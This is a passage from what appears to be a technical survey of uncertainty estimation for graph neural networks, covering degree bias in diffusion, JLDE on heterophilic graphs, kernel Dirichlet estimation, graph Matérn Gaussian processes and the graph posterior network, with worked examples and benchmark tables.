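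Averaging on a logarithmic scale, as energy does, also removes the limit on how far one odd node can lower its neighbours' evidence. If a neighbour averages over five nodes, four with evidence of 10 and an odd one with evidence of one billionth, an ordinary average still gives about 8. The base-10 logarithms are 1 for each of the four nodes and −9 for the odd one, so their average is −1, which corresponds to evidence of 0.1. This may be useful for finding suspicious regions, but it makes ordinary nodes look unfamiliar because of one bad neighbour.

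### Symmetric diffusion and well-connected nodes

The GCN's matrix $\hat{A}$ computes a true average only when a node and its neighbours all have the same number of links. When they don't, it changes scores even if every node starts with the same one. Take the hub with 15 neighbours again, and let every node in the graph have evidence 10. Counting self-links, the hub has 16 links, and its neighbours and their neighbours have four each. One step of symmetric diffusion gives

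$$10\left(\frac{1}{16} + \frac{15}{\sqrt{16 \times 4}}\right) = 19.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10\left(\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{4 \times 16}} + \frac{2}{4}\right) = 8.75$$

for the hub and each of its neighbours. The hub now has more than twice its neighbours' evidence, and the only reason is its number of links.

More steps do not cancel the effect. If a score is proportional to $\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v}$, where $\tilde{d}_v$ is the number of links of node $v$, symmetric diffusion leaves it unchanged:

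$$\sum_{w} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v \tilde{d}_w}} \sqrt{\tilde{d}_w} = \frac{\tilde{d}_v}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v}} = \sqrt{\tilde{d}_v}$$

where the sum runs over $v$ and its neighbours. In a connected graph, repeated diffusion without a restart pushes every non-negative score towards this pattern, so a node with 16 links ends up with twice the score of a node with four. It makes no difference what the score means. Hubs come to look familiar if it measures evidence and suspicious if it measures uncertainty.

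This bias can be mistaken for good uncertainty estimation. In one test, Fuchsgruber and colleagues treated the nodes with the lowest PageRank as out-of-distribution. Energy computed from an ordinary GCN, which uses symmetric diffusion, reached an AUROC of 90.3% on Amazon Photo, a network of products that customers buy together, and 74.2% on CoraML. When they computed the energy without edges and then diffused it with a plain average, AUROC was 53.5% on Amazon Photo and 49.5% on CoraML. They argued that a classifier's confidence should not depend on how central a node is, and that scores on this test reflect the choice of diffusion much more than the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

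Lower confidence on poorly connected nodes was partly justified on Amazon Photo, where the GCN's Brier score was about 0.24 on nodes with low PageRank and 0.13 on the rest. On PubMed it was 0.31 for both groups. *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias* (2024) explains why poorly connected nodes might be harder to classify. Under symmetric diffusion, their representations often lie closer to the boundary between classes than those of well-connected nodes with similarly homophilic neighbourhoods. They also end up near nodes of a different class more often. But raising confidence for nodes with many links raises it for unfamiliar hubs as well as familiar ones, so it cannot replace a check of whether a node resembles the training data.

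The bias also affects the network's internal representations, and so any score based on the distance between them. *How Does Topology Bias Distort Message Passing?* (2024) proves, for a model of message passing in recommender systems, that the squared length of a node's representation is at least proportional to its number of links. Two nodes with similar features can therefore have representations that are far apart because one node has many more links.

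Dividing each node's sum by its own number of links removes the preference for hubs when all scores start out equal, since the average of many tens is ten. But an odd hub then makes far more of the graph look uncertain than an odd node at the edge does. In the example of the odd hub, the shortfall of 10 at that one node grew to a total of about 38 across the hub and its neighbours, because the hub made up a quarter of each neighbour's average. *Sinkhorn Normalization of Diffusion Kernels* (2025) offers a way to avoid both problems by repeating the symmetric normalisation until it converges, which keeps equal scores equal and leaves the total unchanged.

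### Why heterophily changes the problem

On a heterophilic graph, a node's neighbours can be quite different from it and still be normal. Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) asked in *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory* what information the layers of a graph network contain on such graphs, and whether an uncertainty score should rely on the last layer.

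They began with networks that process each item separately, such as image classifiers. Let $Y$ be the label and $Z^{(i)}$ the representation after layer $i$. The mutual information $I(Y; Z^{(i)})$ measures how many bits the representation reveals about the label. Each layer works only with the output of the one before, so

$$I(Y; Z^{(i+1)}) = I(Y; Z^{(i)}) - I(Y; Z^{(i)} \mid Z^{(i+1)}) \le I(Y; Z^{(i)})$$

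By the data processing inequality, no later layer can recover information that an earlier layer discards, including information about the input. If an early layer erases the difference between a familiar image and an unfamiliar one, a score based on the final layer cannot detect that difference.

The inequality fails for message passing, because every layer brings in information from other nodes. Write $G^{(i)}$ for the features of the nodes exactly $i$ hops away and $G^{(0:i)}$ for those of all nodes up to $i$ hops away, including the node itself. Fuchsgruber and colleagues replaced the inequality with an equality that has a loss and a gain:

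$$I(Y; Z^{(i+1)}) = I(Y; Z^{(i)}) - \Delta_{-} + \Delta_{+}$$

$$\Delta_{-} = I(Y; G^{(0:i)} \mid Z^{(i+1)}) - I(Y; G^{(0:i)} \mid Z^{(i)})$$

$$\Delta_{+} = I(Y; G^{(i+1)} \mid G^{(0:i)}) - I(Y; G^{(i+1)} \mid G^{(0:i)}, Z^{(i+1)})$$

The loss $\Delta_{-}$ is how much more label information from the already visible nodes is missing after the new layer than before it, and it can be negative. The gain $\Delta_{+}$ is the new information that the layer keeps from nodes one hop farther out, and it is never negative.

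Suppose a node belongs to one of four equally likely classes, so its label contains two bits of information. The node's own features reveal the first bit, and its neighbours' features reveal the second. Before message passing, the node's representation contains only the first bit. If the first layer keeps only what comes from the neighbours, the representation loses the first bit and gains the second, so it still contains one bit about the label. Either representation alone leaves two classes possible, but both together identify the class.

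The second layer can recover what the first one lost. If the neighbours stored the node's first bit when they received its message, they can send it back. The node's representation then contains both bits, so the second layer's loss is minus one bit. This is impossible in an ordinary network, which stores no other copy of the discarded bit.

### When do more layers bring something new?

The possible gain depends on how much the neighbours' information overlaps with what is already available. Fuchsgruber and colleagues call this overlap information homophily:

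$$h^{(i+1)} = I(G^{(i+1)}; G^{(0:i)}) - I(G^{(i+1)}; G^{(0:i)} \mid Y)$$

The second term removes similarities that have nothing to do with the label. They then proved that

$$\Delta_{+} \le I(Y; G^{(i+1)}) - h^{(i+1)}$$

In the four-class example, the node's own features and its neighbours' features share no information, so $h^{(1)}$ is 0 and the gain can be a full bit. If the neighbours revealed the first bit instead, $h^{(1)}$ would be one bit and the gain would be zero. Fuchsgruber and colleagues conclude that one deep layer is enough on homophilic graphs, but that an uncertainty score for a heterophilic graph should use all the layers together.

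The conclusion is plausible, but it goes beyond the proof, because information homophily differs from the share of links that join nodes of the same class. A two-class graph in which every link joins opposite classes is as heterophilic as possible by the usual measure. But if each node's features reveal its class, its neighbours add no information about its label, so $h^{(1)}$ is one bit and there is no gain. Extra layers help when neighbours differ in an informative way, which heterophily makes possible but does not guarantee. Researchers usually can't check this directly, because computing information homophily requires the joint distribution of the features and labels.

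A second gap between the theory and its use is that the equality concerns information about the label, while spotting an unfamiliar node requires information about the input, such as the words that mark a new field. The support for using all the layers therefore comes mainly from experiments.

### A density over all the layers

The resulting method, joint latent density estimation (JLDE), is simple and needs no extra training. It takes a trained graph network and compresses each layer's representation, keeping at least 95% of the variance. It then joins the compressed representations end to end into one long vector $\tilde{z}_v$ for each node and finds the five nearest training nodes, $N_5(v)$. The uncertainty is

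$$u(v) = \left(\frac{1}{5} \sum_{t \in N_5(v)} \lVert \tilde{z}_v - \tilde{z}_t \rVert\right)^2$$

This method measures latent distance over all the layers at once, using five training nodes instead of one. A large distance means training nodes are sparse in that region, so the estimated density is low. Unlike diffusion, the method does not assume that a node should be as certain as its neighbours.

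Joining the layers before measuring distance can reveal unfamiliar combinations of values that measuring distance in each layer and adding up the results would miss. Suppose that every training node has the value 0 in both of two layers or the value 1 in both. A node with 0 in the first layer and 1 in the second matches training nodes in each layer separately, so only the joint distance reflects the new combination.

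The search for neighbours takes a lot of computation when there are many training nodes. On the largest graph in the study, JLDE took 5.3 seconds, compared with 47.5 for an ensemble of ten networks and 164 for dropout, which runs one network 50 times with random parts switched off.

### Results on heterophilic and homophilic graphs

Fuchsgruber and colleagues focused on two heterophilic graphs. Roman Empire has 22,662 nodes, which are words from a Wikipedia article, and only 5% of its links join nodes of the same class. In Amazon Ratings, which has 24,492 products as nodes, 38% of links do. For comparison, they included the citation networks CoraML and PubMed, where the share is about 80%, and two smaller heterophilic graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel.

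They ran three tests on each graph. In the leave-out-class test, they withheld some classes from training, such as 7 of the 18 in Roman Empire. In the other two, the feature-perturbation tests, they replaced the features of randomly chosen nodes with noise after training. "Near" noise resembled the real features statistically, while "far" noise came from a standard normal distribution. They averaged all results over ten data splits, with ten trained networks per split.

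The table gives the AUROC of each method's epistemic score, in percent. The first four methods use the same kind of GCN, with residual connections that add each layer's input to its output. The graph posterior network is a separate model.

| Graph and test | JLDE | Energy | Energy, diffused | Ensemble | Graph posterior network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, left-out classes | 76.9 | 72.5 | 64.8 | 76.2 | 64.0 |
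| Roman Empire, near noise | 93.8 | 81.3 | 73.4 | 78.2 | 66.4 |
| Roman Empire, far noise | 100.0 | 92.0 | 81.0 | 86.9 | 77.3 |
| Amazon Ratings, left-out classes | 61.2 | 48.9 | 48.0 | 57.9 | 51.5 |
| Amazon Ratings, near noise | 65.4 | 56.1 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 52.4 |
| Amazon Ratings, far noise | 99.2 | 94.4 | 67.2 | 50.4 | 58.5 |
| CoraML, left-out classes | 80.8 | 76.0 | 80.7 | 81.4 | 81.9 |
| CoraML, near noise | 54.9 | 53.3 | 51.0 | 52.8 | 53.8 |
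| CoraML, far noise | 95.7 | 93.5 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.4 |

The two energy columns show the effect of diffusion most directly because they use the same underlying score. For left-out classes, diffusion helped on CoraML and hurt on Roman Empire. For far noise, it hurt on all three graphs, as expected when the odd nodes are scattered.

JLDE did best in every heterophilic row. On Roman Empire, it was far ahead for near noise but less than one point ahead of the ensemble for left-out classes. On Amazon Ratings, its 61.2% for left-out classes was the best result, but all the results were weak. The comparison also included networks designed for heterophilic graphs. One of them, GPRGNN, learns how much weight to give each step of diffusion. With its energy as the score, it reached 70.0% for near noise on Amazon Ratings, ahead of JLDE's 65.4%.

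Real graphs differ in many ways besides homophily, so Fuchsgruber and colleagues also varied homophily in artificial graphs. These had two known classes and a third that the network never saw in training. As they lowered the share of same-class links, the AUROC of their own 2024 method, which relies on diffused energy, fell, while JLDE's held steady. This is better evidence that heterophily itself causes the problem, although it covers only one simple kind of graph.

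Comparisons between layers also support the theory's main prediction. For left-out classes on Roman Empire and Amazon Ratings, the joint density over all layers worked better than any single layer or the sum of separate scores for each layer. On CoraML, the last layer alone did as well as all layers together.

On the homophilic graphs, JLDE roughly matched other scores that work with any trained network, but it was not the best for every kind of unusual node. For left-out classes, GPRGNN's energy reached 87.4% on CoraML, compared with 80.8% for JLDE, and the graph posterior network reached 68.2% on PubMed, compared with 59.4% for JLDE. JLDE detected far noise well on both graphs, at 95.7% and 99.4%. A user who expects new classes on a homophilic graph therefore still has good reason to use the links between nodes.

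The results on Chameleon and Squirrel suggest that JLDE is not a general solution for heterophily. For left-out classes, the graph posterior network did much better than JLDE on both, with 71.6% against 61.5% on Chameleon and 73.5% against 54.7% on Squirrel. For near noise on Squirrel, JLDE fell to 43.1%, which is worse than chance. Dilution may be part of the reason, since a node in Squirrel has 42 neighbours on average and a plain average would give its own features a weight of only about 1/43. A node in Roman Empire has about three neighbours. The type of feature probably matters too, because near noise was also hard to detect on CoraML, where papers have only about five neighbours. Both CoraML and Squirrel describe nodes by the words they contain, and random words with realistic frequencies may not be very unusual inputs for the network.

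Fuchsgruber and colleagues detected misclassified nodes better with the network's ordinary class probabilities than with JLDE or other epistemic scores, so a large distance from the training nodes is not the best guide to whether a prediction is wrong. JLDE does not change those probabilities, so it cannot improve their calibration.

The later paper *Credal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also uses every layer, in networks that output a set of plausible class probabilities instead of a single estimate. It reports state-of-the-art detection of OOD nodes in experiments on homophilic and heterophilic graphs. Heterophily may also make it easier for ensemble members to disagree, but Vieira and colleagues point out that it only loosens a limit on their disagreement, without guaranteeing that they will disagree more.

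## Uncertainty computed from distance on the graph

A modeller can use a formula that makes uncertainty rise far from the training nodes, rather than relying on the network to learn this. One method adds up evidence from the training nodes around each node. Another treats the unknown values as correlated along the edges, so that a label reduces uncertainty mainly at nearby nodes. In their basic forms, both methods use only the edges to compute distance, so they can still estimate uncertainty when the features are uninformative, but they don't detect nodes with unusual features.

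### Adding up evidence from training nodes

In Zhao and colleagues' method from 2020, graph-based kernel Dirichlet estimation, every training node contributes evidence for its own class to every other node. The contribution shrinks with hop distance $d$ along a Gaussian curve:

$$g(d) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \hat{e}_{vc} = \sum_{u \in \mathcal{L},\, y_u = c} g(\text{hops}(v,u)), \qquad \hat{\alpha}_{vc} = \hat{e}_{vc} + 1$$

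The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how far the evidence reaches. With $C$ classes, the vacuity of node $v$ is

$$\hat{u}_v = \frac{C}{C + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{L}} g(\text{hops}(v,u))}$$

Zhao and colleagues set $\sigma = 1$. With the seven classes of Cora, a node whose training nodes all lie at the same distance gets these values:

| Hops | Evidence per training node | Vacuity with 1 training node | Vacuity with 20 training nodes |
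|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.967 | 0.591 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.992 | 0.866 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.99998 | 0.9996 |

Vacuity rises with distance in both columns, but the number of training nodes matters just as much. Zhao and colleagues proved that if one node is at least as far as another from every training node, it has at least as much vacuity. The Gaussian curve falls with distance, so each training node gives the farther node no more evidence than it gives the nearer one. The farther node's total evidence is therefore no larger, and since that total is in the denominator of vacuity, its vacuity is no lower.

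The condition must hold for every training node, not just the nearest, and many pairs of nodes do not meet it. Suppose one node is one hop from one training node and four hops from 19 others, while a second node is two hops from all 20. The first is closer to its nearest training node but has the higher vacuity, 0.966 against 0.866. The proposition also doesn't establish that unfamiliar nodes are far from the training nodes, though this is plausible for a withheld class on a homophilic graph, since its nodes mostly link to one another and none of them is a training node.

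Because the method keeps the evidence for each class separate, it can also measure conflict, which Zhao and colleagues call dissonance. A node with ten training nodes one hop away has a vacuity of 0.74 whatever their classes are. Its dissonance is 0 if all ten belong to one class and 0.26 if they split evenly between two.

### From estimate to training target

The kernel estimate uses no features, so on its own it would waste most of what a graph network can learn. Zhao and colleagues used it as a target for an evidential network's training:

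$$\sum_{v \in \mathcal{L}} \sum_c \left[(y_{vc} - \mathbb{E}[p_{vc}])^2 + \text{Var}(p_{vc})\right] + \lambda_1\, \text{KL}\left[\text{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(\hat{\alpha})\right] + \lambda_2\, \text{KL}\left[p\,\|\,p_{\text{GCN}}\right]$$

Here $y_{vc}$ is 1 for the node's true class and 0 for the others, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term rewards correct and concentrated predictions only at the training nodes, so it does not determine how much evidence the network should predict elsewhere. The second term addresses this by pulling the predicted Dirichlet distributions towards the kernel estimates. The third trains the network to match the class probabilities of an ordinary GCN trained beforehand.

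The kernel term had a large effect on Amazon Photo, where Zhao and colleagues trained on four of the eight product categories and treated the rest as OOD. Adding it raised the AUROC of vacuity from 64.0% to 93.4%, compared with 84.4% for the entropy of an ordinary GCN's predictions. Neither dropout nor imitation of the GCN explains the gain, because adding them without the kernel left vacuity's AUROC at 63% to 64%.

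Amazon Photo was not typical, though. The full method also beat a plain evidential GCN by 29 points on Amazon Computers, but only by three to six points on the other four graphs. On Cora, the kernel term made no real difference to finding misclassified nodes. Dissonance, the best score for that task, reached 82.4% with the term and 82.5% without it. This comparison is weak evidence about the kernel's effect, since Zhao and colleagues had cut its weight $\lambda_1$ from 0.1 to 0.001 for that task. A user who wants one network for both tasks would have to pick a single weight.

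Later results have been much weaker. *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) paired the kernel target with a graph attention network and reported AUROCs near chance for left-out classes on several splits. Cai and colleagues list two other uses of the idea. One is a model for nodes with several labels at once, which refines its evidence with a kernel, and the other is a related model for pixels in remote-sensing images.

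### Why hop distance makes a poor covariance

A Gaussian process describes more completely what we can infer about other nodes from one node's label. It gives each node $v$ an unknown value $f(v)$ and treats all the values as jointly Gaussian, with a covariance $k(v,w)$ for every pair. Observing one value then reduces the variance of the values correlated with it.

It is tempting to reuse the Gaussian curve and set the covariance to $\exp(-d^2/2\kappa^2)$, where $d$ is hop distance. But Borovitskiy, Mostowsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Matérn Gaussian Processes on Graphs* that this typically fails to give a valid covariance. Four nodes joined in a square are enough to see why. With $\kappa = 1$, neighbours have a covariance of 0.607 and opposite corners 0.135. The variance of $f(1) - f(2) + f(3) - f(4)$ would then be

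$$4 - 8 \times 0.607 + 4 \times 0.135 = -0.31$$

and no quantity can have a negative variance. The problem is general for curved spaces. Terenin (2022), in *Gaussian Processes and Statistical Decision-Making in Non-Euclidean Spaces*, cites a theorem that on a smooth surface without missing points or edges, a Gaussian of shortest-path distance is valid for every $\kappa$ only if the surface has the geometry of ordinary flat space. Kernel Dirichlet estimation avoids this trouble because it only adds up evidence, which merely has to be non-negative.

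### Building the Matérn kernel from the edges

Borovitskiy and colleagues started from the graph Laplacian $\Delta$, the matrix with each node's number of links on the diagonal and $-1$ for each pair of linked nodes. Applied to a set of values, it adds up how much each node differs from its neighbours:

$$(\Delta f)(v) = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \left(f(v) - f(w)\right)$$

They then took independent noise $\varepsilon$, with variance 1 at every node, and defined the values $f$ as the solution of

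$$\left(\frac{2\nu}{\kappa^2} I + \Delta\right)^{\nu/2} f = \varepsilon$$

Solving for $f$ multiplies the noise by the inverse of the matrix on the left. Since the noise has covariance $I$ and the matrix is symmetric, the covariance of $f$ is that inverse times itself:

$$K = \left(\frac{2\nu}{\kappa^2} I + \Delta\right)^{-\nu}$$

This is the graph Matérn kernel, named after a family of covariances that statisticians use for ordinary space. The power acts on the eigenvalues of the matrix, not on its entries. Patterns that change little along the edges have small eigenvalues of $\Delta$ and so receive the most variance, which makes linked nodes similar. The length scale $\kappa$ controls how far the similarity extends, and $\nu$ controls smoothness. The result is a valid covariance because its eigenvalues are all positive. An overall factor, which the examples below leave at 1, scales the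 variances.

Suppose the model then observes values at the training nodes, with noise of variance $s^2$. The remaining variance at node $v$ is

$$\text{Var}(f(v) \mid \text{labels}) = k(v,v) - k_{v\mathcal{L}}\left(K_{\mathcal{L}\mathcal{L}} + s^2 I\right)^{-1} k_{\mathcal{L}v}$$

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the training nodes. The formula does not include the observed values, so once the kernel's settings are fixed, the variance depends only on where the labels are. It is the same whether nearby labels agree or conflict.

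### A path of five nodes

Take five nodes in a row, with $\nu = 1$ and $\kappa^2 = 2$, so that $K = (I + \Delta)^{-1}$. An exact label at node 1 gives these variances:

| Node | Hops from the label | Prior variance | Variance after the label | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.618 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.473 | 0.382 | 19% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.455 | 0.441 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.473 | 0.471 | 0.5% |
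| 5 | 4 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.1% |

For example, node 2 has covariance 0.236 with node 1, so its variance after the label is $0.473 - 0.236^2/0.618 = 0.382$. The label's influence fades quickly (final column), and the variance after the label rises at every hop, as it should.

A longer length scale makes the rise steadier. As $\kappa$ grows without limit, the variances at nodes 2 to 5 approach their hop distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Extra routes between nodes lower the variance. In the square, the corner opposite an exact label is two hops away, but its variance approaches 1 instead of 2 because two routes lead there. Kernel Dirichlet estimation would count only the shortest route.

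Borovitskiy and colleagues tried the kernel on San Jose highway speeds, training on data from 250 sensors and testing on 75. The typical error was 11.9 miles per hour, compared with a spread of about 17.1 in the speeds. Uncertainty increased with distance from the sensors, as it did in Vieira and colleagues' later comparison. Because the graph treats the two directions of a highway as separate roads, predictions could differ considerably between sensors on opposite sides. *Gaussian processes for real-time urban traffic estimation using a fleet of drones* (2026) also warns that roads close together on a map may be only weakly connected.

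### High variance without distance

The jump in variance between nodes 4 and 5 in the table comes almost entirely from the prior, not from distance. Node 5 has a higher variance than node 4 even without any labels, because it is at the end of the path and has only one neighbour. The prior variance of a graph Matérn kernel generally differs between nodes, and this can even give a node near the label more variance than one farther away. If the label is at node 4 instead of node 1, node 5 is one hop away and has a variance of 0.50, while node 2 is two hops away and has a variance of 0.46.

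A node's prior variance depends on more than its number of links. Borovitskiy and colleagues found that the variance is much lower at the centre of a star-shaped graph than at its tips, and uniform when every node links to every other. In random graphs, they found a complicated pattern. For a related kernel, the variance at a node depends on how long a random walker starting there takes to return.

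A user who reads the raw variance as distance could therefore mistake a poorly connected node for a distant one. Dividing each variance by its prior value helps. In the example with the label at node 4, node 5 keeps 81% of its prior variance and node 2 keeps 98%, which restores the expected order. However, if values at poorly connected nodes do vary more, the raw variance may better indicate how wrong a prediction could be.

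### Odd features and missing links

Both methods give the wrong signal for some of the four invented papers in Cora. They treat paper A as familiar despite its garbled text, because it cites a training paper. Paper C has ordinary text but no links, so its vacuity is exactly 1. Under the settings used for the path, its variance also stays at the prior value of 1, more than double that of the path's middle node. Paper B, ten hops away, has almost the same vacuity as C because $g(10)$ is less than $10^{-22}$. Yet a network that uses the text might classify both B and C correctly.

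In Cora, 223 of the 2,708 papers are disconnected from the largest connected part of the graph, where Borovitskiy and colleagues tested their kernel. Using labels for 140 randomly chosen papers and no text, the kernel classified 79% of papers in that part correctly. Position alone therefore predicts a paper's field well when homophily is strong. On a heterophilic graph, the variance still falls around every labelled node, although a neighbour's label may be a poor guide to the node's own class.

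Features can be included by multiplying the graph kernel by a second kernel that compares the nodes' texts. Borovitskiy and colleagues describe a product of this form for models with several outputs. If two papers on the path had a text similarity of 0.1, on a scale where identical texts have 1, their covariance would fall to a tenth. An exact label at node 1 would then remove only 0.2% of the variance at node 2 instead of 19%, so a citation alone would no longer make predictions for a garbled paper much more certain. However, a paper must now be close to a labeled one in both the graph and its text to benefit from the label, so the product does not reduce the uncertainty for papers like B and C. Adding the two kernels would reduce it, but the citation would again make the prediction for A somewhat more certain.

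### How far should the evidence reach?

Zhao and colleagues used a bandwidth of 1 on all six of their graphs, which ranged from 2,708 to 34,493 nodes. This is a strong assumption, because with $\sigma = 1$ a training node one hop away counts for as much as 1,808 training nodes four hops away. With $\sigma = 2$, it counts for fewer than seven. A bandwidth of 1 therefore makes nearly everything beyond three hops equally unfamiliar, while a bandwidth of 2 lets a large group of distant training nodes outweigh a near one.

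The settings of a Gaussian process can be learned from the data. Borovitskiy and colleagues adjusted the length scale, smoothness, overall variance and label noise during training. If nearby nodes have unrelated labels, this fitting can shorten the length scale, so that each label has little effect on predictions for neighbouring nodes. But the same length scale applies to the whole graph, and the labelled part may not be typical of the rest.

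### Larger graphs

The time to compute the exact kernel grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Just storing the covariances for the OGBN-Arxiv citation network would take about 230 gigabytes at double precision.

Borovitskiy and colleagues kept only the 500 smoothest patterns on the graph. This saves time but can make the uncertainty too low, a problem known as variance starvation. Suppose the model of the five-node path kept only its smoothest pattern, which has the same value at every node. A single exact label would then reduce the variance to zero everywhere, including four hops away. With 500 patterns the error is much smaller, but it grows as labels accumulate. They also describe an exact method for small whole values of $\nu$ that relies on the inverse of the kernel being mostly zeros.

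Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Random Features for Scalable Gaussian Processes*, replaced the exact kernel with an estimate from random walks. They start a fixed number of walks at every node, and two nodes have a non-zero covariance only if their walks reach a common node, so most covariances are zero. Under mild conditions, the computing time provably grows as the number of nodes to the power 1.5. Skipping the zeros made the computation 50 times faster on a graph of 8,192 nodes, and the method ran on more than a million nodes with one graphics chip. On the San Jose data, a version that learned to weight walks of different lengths beat an exact kernel once it used about 500 walks per node.

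With this estimate, a node whose walks never meet those of a training node still keeps its full prior variance. But with few walks, two nodes at the same distance can get different variances by chance. *Global Optimization on Graph-Structured Data via Gaussian Processes with Spectral Representations* (2025) instead describes the graph with a small number $d$ of dimensions, so its main computation for $n$ nodes grows as $nd^2 + d^3$. It also adjusts the predicted variance when a node's features are uncertain.

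### Noise that follows the graph

A different way to combine features with a graph kernel is to add correlated noise inside a graph network. Xu and Markovich (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation on Graphs with Structure Informed Stochastic Partial Differential Equations*, treat message passing as a process in continuous time:

$$dH(t) = \left(\mathcal{A}H(t) + F(H(t))\right)dt + G(H(t))\,dW(t)$$

The first part updates the representations $H$ through the graph, as layers do in an ordinary network. The second adds random noise $W$, with a strength $G$ that the network learns. Running the process several times gives several predictions for each node, and the entropy of their average is the uncertainty score.

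An earlier model of this kind, graph stochastic neural diffusion (GNSD), used noise whose covariance was the Laplacian. Each node's noise variance was its number of links, and nodes without a direct link had uncorrelated noise. Xu and Markovich replaced the Laplacian with the graph Matérn kernel, so that noise at distant nodes can be correlated too. A smaller $\nu$ spreads the correlation further. On the five-node path with $\kappa^2 = 2$, raising $\nu$ from 1 toward infinity lowers the correlation between the two ends from 0.029 to 0.019 and raises the correlation between the first two nodes from 0.44 to 0.73.

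The SISPDE model uses the prior covariance without conditioning it on the training nodes, so the noise is no larger far from the labels than near them, apart from differences in prior variance. Any rise in uncertainty with distance must come from what the network learned about the representations.

The table compares the two noise models by AUROC in percent, averaged over five runs. In the feature test, Xu and Markovich added Gaussian noise to some nodes' features.

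| Graph | Left-out classes, GNSD | Left-out classes, SISPDE | Noisy features, GNSD | Noisy features, SISPDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 95.8 | 96.9 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| PubMed | 79.9 | 81.5 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| Roman Empire | 56.4 | 69.5 | 62.1 | 63.4 |
| Amazon Ratings | 53.9 | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| Tolokers | 51.9 | 68.4 | 42.6 | 95.2 |

The new noise made little difference on the two citation networks, where neighbours' labels are informative. The large gains were on Roman Empire and Tolokers, whose neighbouring labels are uninformative, though the 95.2% result on Tolokers varied by about nine points between runs. Both models performed close to chance on Amazon Ratings. Smaller values of $\nu$ also worked best on the graphs with uninformative neighbours, which fits the idea that useful correlations there extend beyond direct links.

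Another experiment suggests that the kernel helps by connecting distant nodes. Xu and Markovich removed links between weakly correlated nodes, added links between strongly correlated ones, and trained an ordinary GCN on the new graph. For left-out classes, its AUROC rose from 53.2% to 64.5% on Roman Empire and from 48.7% to 64.9% on Tolokers, without any noise in the network.

Xu and Markovich approximate the kernel with a polynomial to avoid the cubic cost, but hubs (nodes with many links) can make this slow. With $\nu = 1$ and $\kappa^2 = 2$, halving their upper bound on the error takes one more term if no node has more than eight links, but about 70 more if one node has 800. They leave larger graphs to future work. *Hypergraph Neural Stochastic Diffusion* (2026) extends structured noise to hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes.

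## Evidence from feature density, spread to neighbours

The graph posterior network (GPN), which Stadler and colleagues introduced in 2021, differs from kernel Dirichlet estimation in that it gets its evidence from the features and uses the edges only to spread it. Each node therefore has two uncertainty scores, one before spreading and one after, which can differ widely.

### From features to pseudo-counts

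GPN first encodes each node without using the edges. The encoder $f$, an ordinary neural network, turns the node's features $x_v$ into a short list of $H$ numbers, $z_v = f(x_v)$. For a paper in CoraML, it turns 2,879 word features into 16 numbers.

GPN then estimates, separately for each class, how densely the nodes of that class fill each part of this latent space. The estimate comes from a normalizing flow, a chain of learned, reversible distortions that reshapes a simple bell-shaped distribution and keeps its total probability at one. Multiplying by a constant $N$, the certainty budget, turns density into evidence:

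$$\beta_{vc} = N \, P(z_v \mid c)\, P(c), \qquad \alpha_{vc} = 1 + \sum_{u} \Pi_{vu}\, \beta_{uc}$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of class $c$, and $\Pi_{vu}$ is the personalised PageRank weight of node $u$ for node $v$, as in APPNP. The 1 is a uniform prior, so a node with no evidence has equal probabilities for every class. Each density must integrate to one, so raising it in one region lowers it somewhere else, and GPN therefore cannot give high evidence everywhere. An evidential network that outputs its pseudo-counts directly does not have this constraint.

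Stadler and colleagues set the budget to $N = (4\pi)^{H/2}$, which is about 620 million for 16 dimensions. The budget has to be large because densities in high-dimensional spaces are tiny. A standard normal distribution in 16 dimensions has a peak density of $(2\pi)^{-8}$, or about one in 2.4 million, so the total evidence at the peak is $2^8 = 256$. This evidence is very sensitive to how tightly the encoder packs a class. Halving the spread in every direction would raise the peak by a factor of 65,536.

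### One garbled paper, step by step

Suppose two equally common classes each have a standard normal density around their own centre in a 16-dimensional latent space. The evidence for a class at distance $d$ from its centre is then $128\,e^{-d^2/2}$. A garbled paper and three ordinary papers all link to one another and to no other papers. With a restart probability of 0.1, each paper's final evidence is 0.1 times its own initial evidence plus 0.9 times the average initial evidence of all four.

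| | Garbled paper | Each ordinary paper |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centres of classes 1 and 2 | 6 and 6 | 2 and 6 |
| Own evidence for class 1 | 0.000002 | 17.3 |
| Evidence for class 1 after diffusion | 11.7 | 13.4 |
| Dirichlet parameters | 12.7 and 1.0 | 14.4 and 1.0 |
| Probability of class 1 | 93% | 94% |
| Vacuity before diffusion | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Vacuity after diffusion | 0.15 | 0.13 |

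Before diffusion, the prediction for the garbled paper is maximally uncertain. Diffusion gives the paper a confident label, which is probably correct, and leaves its vacuity barely above that of its neighbours.

### How much evidence does training ask for?

Stadler and colleagues trained the encoder and the densities together, with diffusion in place. The loss at a training node is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha)}\left[-\log p_y\right] - \lambda\, H\left[\text{Dir}(\alpha)\right]$$

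The first term averages the usual classification loss over the predicted distribution, and the second lowers the total when that distribution is more spread out. With two classes and evidence $e$ for the correct one only, the first term equals $1/(e+1)$, which keeps falling as the evidence grows. With the second term included, the total is smallest at $e = 1/\lambda$. On the citation networks $\lambda$ was 0.001, which puts the minimum at $e = 1{,}000$ regardless of the number of labelled papers.

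The pseudo-counts therefore don't count anything in the data, but they can still rank nodes by how familiar they are, and AUROC measures only this ranking.

### Three guarantees

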